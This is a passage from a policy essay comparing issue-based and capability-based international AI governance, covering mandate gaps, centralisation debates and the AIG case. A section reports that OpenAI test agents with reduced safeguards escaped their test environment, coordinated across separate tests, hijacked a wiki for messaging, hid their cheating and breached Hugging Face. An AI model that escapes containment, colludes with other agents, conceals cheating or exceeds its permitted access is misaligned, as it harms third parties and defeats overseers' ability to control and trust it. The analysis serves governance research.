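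Political positions can change quickly after a disaster or a narrow escape. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a shock that led rivals to cooperate. The NPT opened for signature six years later. By then the IAEA had trained inspectors, so governments could give it a larger job. No equivalent agency exists for AI, and the technical methods of verification will take years to develop even if the leading states agree to use them.

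## Which catastrophic AI risks fall between mandates?

No global agency inspects advanced AI, so any catastrophic AI risk has to fit the mandates of institutions that governments created for other purposes. A mandate gap can arise in four ways. The simplest is an unassigned task, which no institution has the job of doing. Under a harm-only mandate, an institution covers the damage but not the AI system that helps cause it. In a split view, several institutions each see part of a danger, but none sees enough to act. An institution may also have a mandate without power, where it has the job but can't inspect, give orders or punish.

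Each kind of gap needs a different fix. If a mandate covers only harm, governments could widen its wording. If several bodies each see only part of a risk, governments could have them share reports. If a body has a mandate but lacks the power to carry it out, governments could give it inspectors and money. Only a task assigned to no one clearly calls for creating a new body or giving an existing one a new duty.

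### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins for hostile use, "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban therefore covers a pathogen designed with an AI model, but the convention does not mention the model itself. Its closest provision is Article IV, which requires each government to "prohibit and prevent" the making of such weapons on its territory. A government could read that as a duty to control dangerous models or as a duty to police laboratories.

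Nobody checks whether countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators worked for six years on an inspection protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A government that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The convention therefore has little power to enforce its harm-only mandate. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every country to have laws that keep biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, but each country writes and enforces its own.

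Export controls come closer to covering the tools. The Australia Group, an informal club of 42 countries and the EU, agrees on which pathogens and laboratory equipment should require an export license. Its lists include some software for machines that make DNA, but they were written for biological equipment, not general-purpose AI models. China and Russia are not members, and export controls don't restrict users in the developer's own country.

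Someone with a design still needs the DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. Since 2009 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group, have agreed to check their customers and compare orders with the genes of known dangerous organisms. But in 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the genes of toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

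These barriers all apply to germs, equipment or orders. None requires an international body to find out, before a model is released, how much it could help someone make a weapon.

### Cyberattacks

The main treaty on computer crime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, requires its parties to punish people who enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". This covers a hacker who uses an AI model. The convention also covers people who supply hacking programs, but only programs "designed or adapted primarily" for crime. A general-purpose model that can write both essays and attack code would not normally meet that definition.

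An agent that breaks into a system without instructions is harder to deal with, because a program can't have criminal intent. Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable if poor supervision made a crime possible, but only if a person acting under its authority committed the crime. The UN's cybercrime convention, adopted in 2024, also concentrates on offenders and on sharing evidence about them. Both conventions have mandates limited to harm, and they may not cover even the harm done by an unsupervised agent.

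### Nuclear command and other military systems

Nuclear command is the system of people, sensors and communications through which a leader would order a launch. AI could make it more dangerous by misclassifying harmless sensor readings as an attack, or by leaving officials less time to question a warning.

No international body is assigned to oversee AI in nuclear command. The IAEA's safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are meant to prevent "diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons", so they don't cover the command systems of countries that already have the weapons. The closest thing to a rule is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only two of the nine nuclear-armed states made it, and nobody verifies that they comply.

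Most AI rules don't cover other military AI either. The EU's AI Act excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so it still covers a model that a company sells to both armies and the public. The UN's scientific panel studies only non-military AI.

Older law does apply. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be illegal. Each government carries out its own review and need not publish it. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. The review also concerns compliance with the laws of war, which is a separate question from whether operators could stop the system if it malfunctioned.

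### Automated research and loss of control

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, could speed up progress until people can no longer check each new system before the next one replaces it. People could then lose control of AI systems, though that could also happen for other reasons.

No international body has the power to prevent either. The UN Panel comes closest, since it warned in its July report about losing control of increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. But its job is to inform governments, and its reports must not prescribe policy.

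The EU has assigned part of the task. The AI Act's preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" and training other models among the risks, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it belongs in the regulated class. Developers of models in that class must consider what their models can do without supervision. But these duties, like the rest of the Act, may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

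California's SB 53 also treats a model that evades human control as a catastrophic risk, but it mostly makes developers publish their own plans and follow them. OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments that cover loss of control, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the possibility of AI fully automating its own development among the challenges California has yet to respond to.

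### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is an example of these gaps. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the trouble began on 7 May and that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites an earlier account from Reuters' sources, which put the agents' escape from the test environment between 11 and 13 July. The date from OpenAI's staff is probably more reliable.

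Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the attack, as OpenAI acknowledged, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Reuters' sources said OpenAI learned of the attack only from that announcement. OpenAI took public responsibility on 21 July, twelve days after the agents got in.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined. About 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

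The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The agents communicated across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate and tried to hide their cheating.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate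 safety instructions. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but said that stopping the agents in this case did not show people could control more capable ones.

The brief also says that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. The Panel couldn't solve this problem by itself because it relied on what the two companies disclosed, on wider research and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

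OpenAI had limited METR's access. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Panel's mandate therefore lets it study loss of control but gives it no right to the evidence.

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson (2026), who study AI and society, reject the Panel's approach, arguing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that its brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model and neglects ordinary company liability. The Panel did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, so the two accounts are closer than this criticism suggests. But the criticism matters for the choice of regulator. If the main failure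 was a company's carelessness, courts and existing agencies may be able to deal with it. If the training produced agents that look for ways around their safeguards, someone also has to examine the training.

### Who had a duty, and who acted?

California's emergency services office receives incident reports under SB 53. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

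California and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words as New York, including the exception for a model that deceives its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the exception's hardest condition was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also found the rule circular, since a company has to know how dangerous an incident was before it can tell whether to report it, but the report is supposed to help people determine that danger.

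In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission couldn't yet enforce this requirement in July, and it was unclear whether the duty covered an internal test. OpenAI later filed an EU report on another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If regulators had heard about the wiki before July, they would have had a warning.

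California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also mentions a reported federal inquiry. In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

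| Authority | Duty before 9 July | Action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency services office | Receive incident reports and summaries of companies' own risk assessments | Decided that the breach was not reportable |
| California's attorney general | Enforce SB 53 and other state law | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit |
| EU AI Office | Supervise models on the EU market, without enforcement powers until August | Sent AI companies formal requests for information |
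| US Federal Trade Commission | Enforce consumer protection law | Reportedly opened an inquiry into several developers |
| UN Panel | Summarise research on non-military AI | Published its brief |

None of these authorities had a duty to check OpenAI's test environment before the test began.

### What might a capability regime have required?

Any answer is inference, because no regime of this kind with strong powers existed in 2026. If one had existed, with authority over any model as soon as it became capable enough, released or not, it would have covered the unreleased model from the first tests.

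The regime could have required an outside check of the test environment before OpenAI reduced the safeguards. Given the Panel's finding about basic cybersecurity, that check might well have found the weakness. The regime could also have required reports of near misses. If it had set California's 15-day deadline, a report on the events of 7 May would have been due on 22 May, 48 days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

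The early report is the less reliable of these two measures, because a company can't report a warning sign it hasn't recognised, and a regulator may not understand the report in time. Even a duty to report the breach itself within fifteen days would have made little difference. Counted from Hugging Face's announcement, the deadline would have been 31 July, ten days after OpenAI came forward voluntarily.

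A capability trigger wouldn't have been enough either. SB 53 already has one, a compute threshold, and the breach still fell outside its reporting rules. The outcome depended on whether the law imposed duties before release and let someone check that developers met them.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and an annual audit could easily have taken place months before the test. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked for such an update (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

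The case also doesn't require a single world agency. A national cybersecurity regulator with authority over AI laboratories could have made the same check. A world agency's particular advantage would be collecting incident reports from many countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that some US state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use, so one government may hold a warning that another needs.

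### What a capability regime would miss

Capability rules have gaps of their own, beginning with specialised biological models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released in 2025, generates DNA instead of text. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, that took:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

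Evo 2's training compute was less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. Its developers left viruses that infect people and other complex organisms out of its training data, but no compute threshold required them to. The EU's rules also apply only to general-purpose models, and a DNA model may not count as one, however much compute it uses.

Legislators could set a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 order on AI did so, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold more than twentyfold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate threshold for biology would make a capability regime more like an issue-based one. DNA screening has the advantage that a company can check a requested sequence without knowing whether a model designed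 it.

Many weak systems can also cause trouble together. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped to drive the Dow Jones Industrial Average down by almost 1,000 points, most of which it recovered within minutes. None of the programs was close to a frontier model. The financial regulator soon introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. It could do this because its mandate covered the market and not only the software. AI agents could interact in less familiar settings. *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can develop unpredictably and affect one another, and that the AI Act only partly addresses the resulting risks.

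A capability regulator that tests models one at a time could miss risks from agents working together, even when the models are powerful. The number of agents and the connections between them depend on who deploys them, and neither appears in a model's test score. In the Hugging Face case, the models were frontier models, but the agents' cooperation was also part of the problem.

Ordinary models can do serious harm if people use them badly. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which families' childcare benefits to check, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh rules and careless officials caused much of the harm. A test of the model's general ability would have revealed nothing alarming. The Dutch data protection authority, a regulator organized by issue area, later fined the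 tax authority. A similar mistake at a chemical plant or power station could kill people. The AI Act covers safety systems in critical infrastructure because of how they are used, so a low capability score doesn't exempt their developers.

Gradual harm is the hardest case for both designs. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights weaken a society over many years. These problems worsen one another until a shock the society could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

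This argument is hard to test because nobody can predict which small harms will combine. Societies also repair themselves, so a long list of problems doesn't prove that a collapse is coming. But the argument does show a weakness in rules triggered by one large event. SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage, which the California State Assembly describes, applies to a single incident. Ten thousand separate AI-assisted frauds of $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in damage, but none would come near the threshold.

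Issue bodies would notice more of the individual harms. Police would see the frauds, election officials the false stories, and labour ministries the lost jobs. They could still miss the way these problems reinforce one another. A capability regulator would see even less, since much of the harm could come from models below its threshold. A body that collects evidence from many fields, as the UN Panel does, would be best placed to notice these connections, but it would need other institutions to act on what it found.

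The table compares the two structures risk by risk. Its ratings are judgements, and they assume that issue bodies keep roughly their present mandates and that a capability regulator can inspect developers and stop a release.

| Risk | Main gap today | Divided by issue | Triggered by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model helps someone make a pathogen | Harm-only mandate; no power to verify | Partial: can stop materials and DNA orders | Better: can test the model before release |
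| A small biological model designs a pathogen | Harm-only mandate | Better: screening works whatever the model's size | Poor, unless biology has its own threshold |
| A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | Harm-only mandate | Good at pursuing offenders, late at prevention | Better at prevention, with no role in policing |
| Agents attack without instructions | Split view; weak duties before release | Poor: criminal law looks for a human offender | Better, if it covers internal tests |
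| AI errors in nuclear command | Unassigned task | Poor: no body covers it | Poor, unless nuclear states admit inspectors |
| Other military AI | Exemptions; states review themselves | Partial: the laws of war apply | Poor if it keeps the same exemptions |
| Automated AI research and loss of control | Unassigned internationally; limited powers in the EU and California | Poor: it belongs to no older field | Better, if it covers unreleased models |
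| Many weak systems interact | Split view | Good within one field, poor across several | Poor: each model is below the threshold |
| Unsafe use of an ordinary model | Varies by field and country | Better: rules follow the use | Poor |
| Gradual social harm | Split view | Partial: sees the pieces but not how they combine | Poor |

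## Would one AI body work better than many?

Much of the debate over whether to have one AI body or many starts from six considerations that Cihon and colleagues drew from the history of other regimes. In their view, political power and efficient participation favour a central body. Its slowness and brittleness count against it, as does the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either structure, depending on the design. They did not weight the six considerations, so the even split doesn't mean the two structures are equally good.

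### Power and cost

An institution with authority over a whole field has more influence over governments than a dozen small ones. Cihon and colleagues thought this would matter especially for AI, because a central body could employ forecasters and change its rules when they foresaw a new danger. Without such a body, forecasts may not lead to new rules. Governments, companies and campaigners discuss the internet at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, for example, but have no mandate to negotiate agreements. The members of the UN's AI panel are similarly limited.

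Centralisation doesn't create this power by itself, though. Cihon and colleagues point out that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO all had explicit American support, and their influence may have reflected the power of their backers. A central AI body that the United States opposed would not have the same influence, even with the same structure.

Separate bodies each need a secretariat, meetings and reports, and on AI they also compete for the same machine-learning specialists. Campaign groups can't send people to every forum, and if only companies can afford to attend, they meet less opposition when they try to shape the rules. A single body would save more on travel and technical staff than on subject experts, because it would still need specialists in each danger.

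### Slow to build and hard to change

International talks on a new technology tend to drag on when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Cihon and colleagues found both conditions in AI. While diplomats negotiate, the leading states and developers can settle the matter in practice.

Separate bodies aren't necessarily faster, as ten years of talks on autonomous weapons show. But a delay in one body need not hold up the others, whereas a delay on one issue can hold up an entire comprehensive treaty.

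Once established, a central body risks becoming brittle, because the fixed rules and voting rights that make an institution stable can also prevent it from adapting. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the International Labour Organization, where employers' associations and trade unions vote alongside governments. In the 1990s its members had great difficulty changing who took part and how they made rules.

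An AI body could become outdated much faster. Suppose its treaty had set a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and required every member's consent to change it. A single government whose companies benefited from that threshold could block any update as training methods improved. Cihon and colleagues regard brittleness as mostly a matter of design, and suggest scheduled renegotiation, rules that expire unless members renew them, and a modular structure that can take on new subjects. But opponents can also use a revision to weaken the rules, as they did in the shipping talks.

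### Who would capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that officials serve the industry instead of the public. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, critics accused the WHO of giving in to corporate influence. A review committee reported in 2011 that it had found no misconduct, but it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

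If AI had a single regulator, lobbyists would have only one body to influence. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think an IAEA-like body for AI would be at higher risk of capture than the IAEA, because large technology companies have commercial reasons to shape its rules. Those companies also have the models and much of the expertise that inspectors would need.

Some AI companies want such a body. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The companies may well be sincere, but a company that helps found a regulator gets an early say in its rules, and strict licensing could keep smaller competitors out.

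Having many bodies is only a partial defence against corporate influence, because a rich company can attend every forum while its critics cannot. A mixed membership doesn't guarantee independence either. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI with campaigners and academics, but the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020. Roberts and colleagues report that Access Now had concluded the partnership was failing to change its member companies' attitudes.

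### Members, forums and coordination

The trade-off between a treaty's breadth and depth is unusually severe for AI, because the United States and China, the two countries whose membership in a strict treaty matters most, are the most likely to refuse to join. Cihon and colleagues mention that several small treaties on military AI, covering subjects such as testing standards and liability, could get around this problem because powerful states could ratify at least some of them.

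Forum shopping has sometimes produced results. In the 1990s, campaigners and some governments gave up on banning anti-personnel landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A landmine ban still protects people in the countries that join, but a treaty on loss of control over AI would achieve much less without the countries where developers build the most capable models.

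In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, so its supporters took the idea to the OECD, and 15 founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Changing forums saved the project, but Roberts and colleagues found in 2024 that the partnership's members had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance.

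Separate institutions can also learn to coordinate. The GATT and many smaller trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, though this took decades. Cihon and colleagues therefore advised governments to monitor the existing AI bodies before deciding whether to centralise. They proposed three questions:

- Do the bodies' rules and principles contradict one another?
- Are the bodies taking steps to complement one another?
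- Are they organising themselves to fill gaps?

The evidence since then is discouraging on the second and third questions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred AI institutions in 2025 and found no hierarchy and only weak specialisation by function. The division of labour that supporters of many bodies hope for had barely developed. The gap on high-level machine intelligence that Cihon and colleagues identified in 2020 also remains open.

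"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" does not recommend centralising at once, because a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective institution that survives can block better efforts for years. If it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later, sounder proposals.

### The case for a network

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution article, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature". They prefer a network of networks, modelled on the internet, where data can take another route if a cable fails. With many institutions at work, a setback in one need not stop the rest, and governments can see which experiments succeed.

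Their main example is the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Another 49 governments joined a group supporting the code, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they apply it, which is fast by diplomatic standards.

The comparison with the internet has a weakness. Internet data can take another route to the same destination, but if a developer refuses to let a government institute test its model, the OECD can't run the test instead. The G7 example is good evidence that a network can spread a voluntary code, but not that it can inspect developers. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the internet later, which may not be possible after an irreversible accident.

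Roberts and colleagues are more critical of the existing institutions, which they call a weak regime complex because the bodies mostly work separately. They identify two sets of obstacles to stronger governance. First-order problems come from rivalry between states, which see AI as a source of advantage and don't trust one another to keep agreements. Second-order problems come from the institutions themselves, which have more members than they used to, deal with more complicated subjects and have overlapping mandates.

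A new central body would face both sets of obstacles, so Roberts and colleagues propose strengthening existing bodies instead. These bodies would align their goals, share information, form partnerships and agree on how to settle conflicts. The OECD could supply expert analysis for now. As a precedent, they point to climate policy after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed, when governments relied less on one central bargain and encouraged cities and companies to act as well.

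They admit that participants in such a system may shirk their responsibilities or break their promises, and their own evidence shows how serious this problem is. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its AI recommendation in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply its policy tools by March 2023. Better communication between UNESCO and the OECD would not have made the other members do so.

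Some of their case against an IAEA for AI is also out of date. They wrote that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, which is true of copied model weights but not of advanced chips. They also wrote that governments did not agree that AI posed an existential risk, the way they had about nuclear weapons. More leaders now take that risk seriously, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that President Trump has called it a "hoax".

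Klein and Patrick's 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, mainly predicts that several institutions will govern AI, because the work involves four different tasks: understanding the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. Each task needs an institution with different members. A scientific panel can include nearly every country, while a security agreement may work only among a few. Governments can also begin with non-binding promises while a treaty is out of reach.

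Klein and Patrick warn that multiple institutions with no one coordinating them may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. They also warn that dissatisfied states may set up rival bodies, particularly when they are strategic adversaries.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization fits the second warning. Guey and colleagues compared its proposed design with fourteen other AI institutions and agreements. Western-led bodies tended to admit countries that shared certain values and to concentrate on rights and safety. The Chinese proposal would admit any sovereign state and put development first, a combination they did not find in any established multilateral body. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that the organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. It may serve countries that the Western-led bodies leave out, but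 two camps with separate safety rules would be harder to coordinate than two agencies that cover separate subjects.

Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, returned to the question in a 2025 book. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the book, praises him for resisting the search for a single blueprint. It describes the deeper problem as many actors with unequal power and different incentives building a structure with "no common set of plans".

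### Racing and irreversible harm

Supporters of central control start from the worst outcomes, such as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal and acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Their case depends partly on racing between developers. Suppose two developers would each like to spend another year on safety. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors, and the other may build the dangerous system anyway. Each has a reason to continue, even though both would prefer a shared pause. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks of loss of control and misuse.

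An aviation or health regulator can't stop such a race, because the overall pace of AI development is outside its mandate. Even with twenty sets of sectoral rules, neither developer could be sure that the other had slowed down, so they need a common commitment that someone can check.

That commitment could be quite narrow, and would not require one institution to deal with medicine and labour as well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a conditional treaty that a compute threshold would trigger. The race is also not completely automatic. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed their own company's development without a treaty, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead,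 and that kind of pressure could end a voluntary slowdown.

The second part of the argument for central control is that some harm is irreversible. Kerry and colleagues expect some governance experiments to fail, which is acceptable when people can learn from the failure and correct it, but not when the first failure releases an engineered pathogen or an AI system that nobody can stop.

But irreversibility is also a reason not to rely on a single regulator, because its mistake would be just as permanent. Supporters of one body therefore have to show that it would be more reliable than several, and they can't do that by pointing to how serious the harm would be.

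### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple model helps to identify which assumptions matter. All its numbers are invented and do not describe any real institution.

Suppose three bodies have the same remit, and each independently catches half of the risks in it. The chance that all three miss a given risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. Now suppose that 40% of all risks lie outside every remit. The three bodies then catch:

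0.60 × 0.875 = 52.5% of all risks

One body that covers everything and catches 70% does better than the three bodies, but it might never form or might fail later. If the chance of that is p, and nobody else catches anything in that case, its expected catch rate is 0.70 × (1 − p). When p is 25%, this equals the three bodies' rate of 52.5%, so the three bodies do better if p is above 25%.

The comparison depends heavily on what share of risks falls outside every body's mandate. If only 20% did, the three bodies would catch 70% of risks, as many as the single body would if it were certain to succeed. The single body also needs to be better at finding risks than each of the three. If it caught only 50%, it would do slightly worse than the three even if it were certain to succeed.

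Independence between regulators is the least realistic assumption. They may all rely on the same tests or on what a developer chooses to disclose, as the EU and the UN panel partly had to after the Hugging Face breach. A model that hides an ability from one evaluator may hide it from all of them.

If a fifth of the risks in their remit are invisible to all three bodies, but each body still catches half of all the risks, then each must catch 62.5% of the visible ones. Together they catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or about 76%, of all the risks. In the extreme case, all three catch exactly the same risks, and the second and third bodies add nothing.

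| How the three bodies' mistakes are related | Caught within the remit | Caught overall | Chance of failure at which one body loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87.5% | 52.5% | 25% |
| One-fifth of risks invisible to all three | 76% | 45% | 35% |
| All three miss the same risks | 50% | 30% | 57% |

More bodies therefore help only if they get their information in different ways. Three agencies that read the same company report will find little more than one would, while an agency with its own inspectors adds much more.

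The last column also assumes that governments replace the three bodies with one. If the talks fail and the three carry on, governments lose time and attention but still catch 52.5%. It would be worse if a central body took over the others' staff and mandates and then performed badly. If it caught 40%, governments would be worse off than before, even though the new body had never formally failed. Cihon and colleagues feared this outcome.

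Finally, the model gives every risk equal weight. If the risks that no body covers include loss of control over AI, the 40% figure greatly understates the harm from leaving them out.

### Did the events of 2026 support either side?

In the autumn of 2026, Trump and Xi reached narrow understandings on AI incidents and military AI, although Trump had rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Supporters of having many AI bodies can fairly cite this as a sign that rivals will agree on single issues even when one of them rejects a general scheme.

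The November understanding on military AI came in the same week that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement. If the two governments had linked chips and military AI, the chip dispute might have blocked agreement on both. Kerry and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that cooperation between the US and China would be limited, and that any broader limits on military AI would depend on these two countries.

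However, this is evidence about what governments will sign, not about what prevents harm. As announced, neither understanding provides for inspections. The two governments also used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text about "SI incidents" and a Chinese one about "AI incidents". Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

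American opposition extends beyond a single world body. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the G20 summit due in Miami in December, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. That position would obstruct both a central agency and a stronger network. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

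The two governments therefore disagree about whether any international body should have authority over AI, which is a different question from how many bodies there should be. Cihon and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the real problem might be geopolitical, and that centralising could use up scarce political attention without solving it.

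## How could issue bodies and a capability regulator be combined?

Governments could keep the existing bodies for aviation, health and finance and add a regulator for the most capable models. A risk could then fall outside both the existing bodies' mandates and the new regulator's. Finance is the best example of this problem, because one company's collapse in 2008 helped persuade governments to create stronger bodies to monitor risks across regulators' mandates.

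### An insurer with a hundred regulators

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with $1 trillion in assets and regulators in more than 100 countries. American states supervised its main insurance companies. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised the group as a whole, but only because the OTS supervised companies that owned savings banks and AIG owned one with $1.1 billion in assets, about 0.1% of the group's total.

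The danger came from two other businesses. One AIG unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a fee and promises to pay if a debt goes bad. By the end of 2005 it had $80 billion of them, and those that later caused trouble covered debt backed mainly by risky American mortgages. If that debt lost value or AIG's credit rating fell, AIG had to hand over cash as a guarantee. AIG's insurance companies also lent out securities for cash, most of which they had to repay or renew about every two weeks, but they had invested much of it in longer-term mortgage debt. When the housing market fell, both businesses needed cash at once. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took an 80% stake.

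Michael Finn, an OTS regional director, blamed the law for regulators' failure to intervene. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), he said that Congress had designed the agency's powers to protect the savings bank, and that no agency had authority over risks to the whole financial system. The official inquiry into the crisis was harsher, concluding that AIG had picked a weak regulator and that the OTS "did not understand its responsibility to oversee the entire company" (Insurance Journal, 2011). State insurance supervisors, who might have recognised the swaps as a kind of insurance, were barred from regulating them. C.K. Lee, who ran the OTS team, admitted in ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* that "we missed the impact" of the terms requiring AIG to hand over cash.

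Finn had an interest in blaming the law, and parts of his testimony weaken his case. The OTS could examine the whole group, and from 2006 it held yearly meetings with AIG's foreign and state regulators. A gap in mandates was therefore only part of the problem at AIG. The OTS could see most of the danger but didn't understand it. An AI coordinator whose staff couldn't interpret a model's test results could fail in the same way.

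### Watching across mandates

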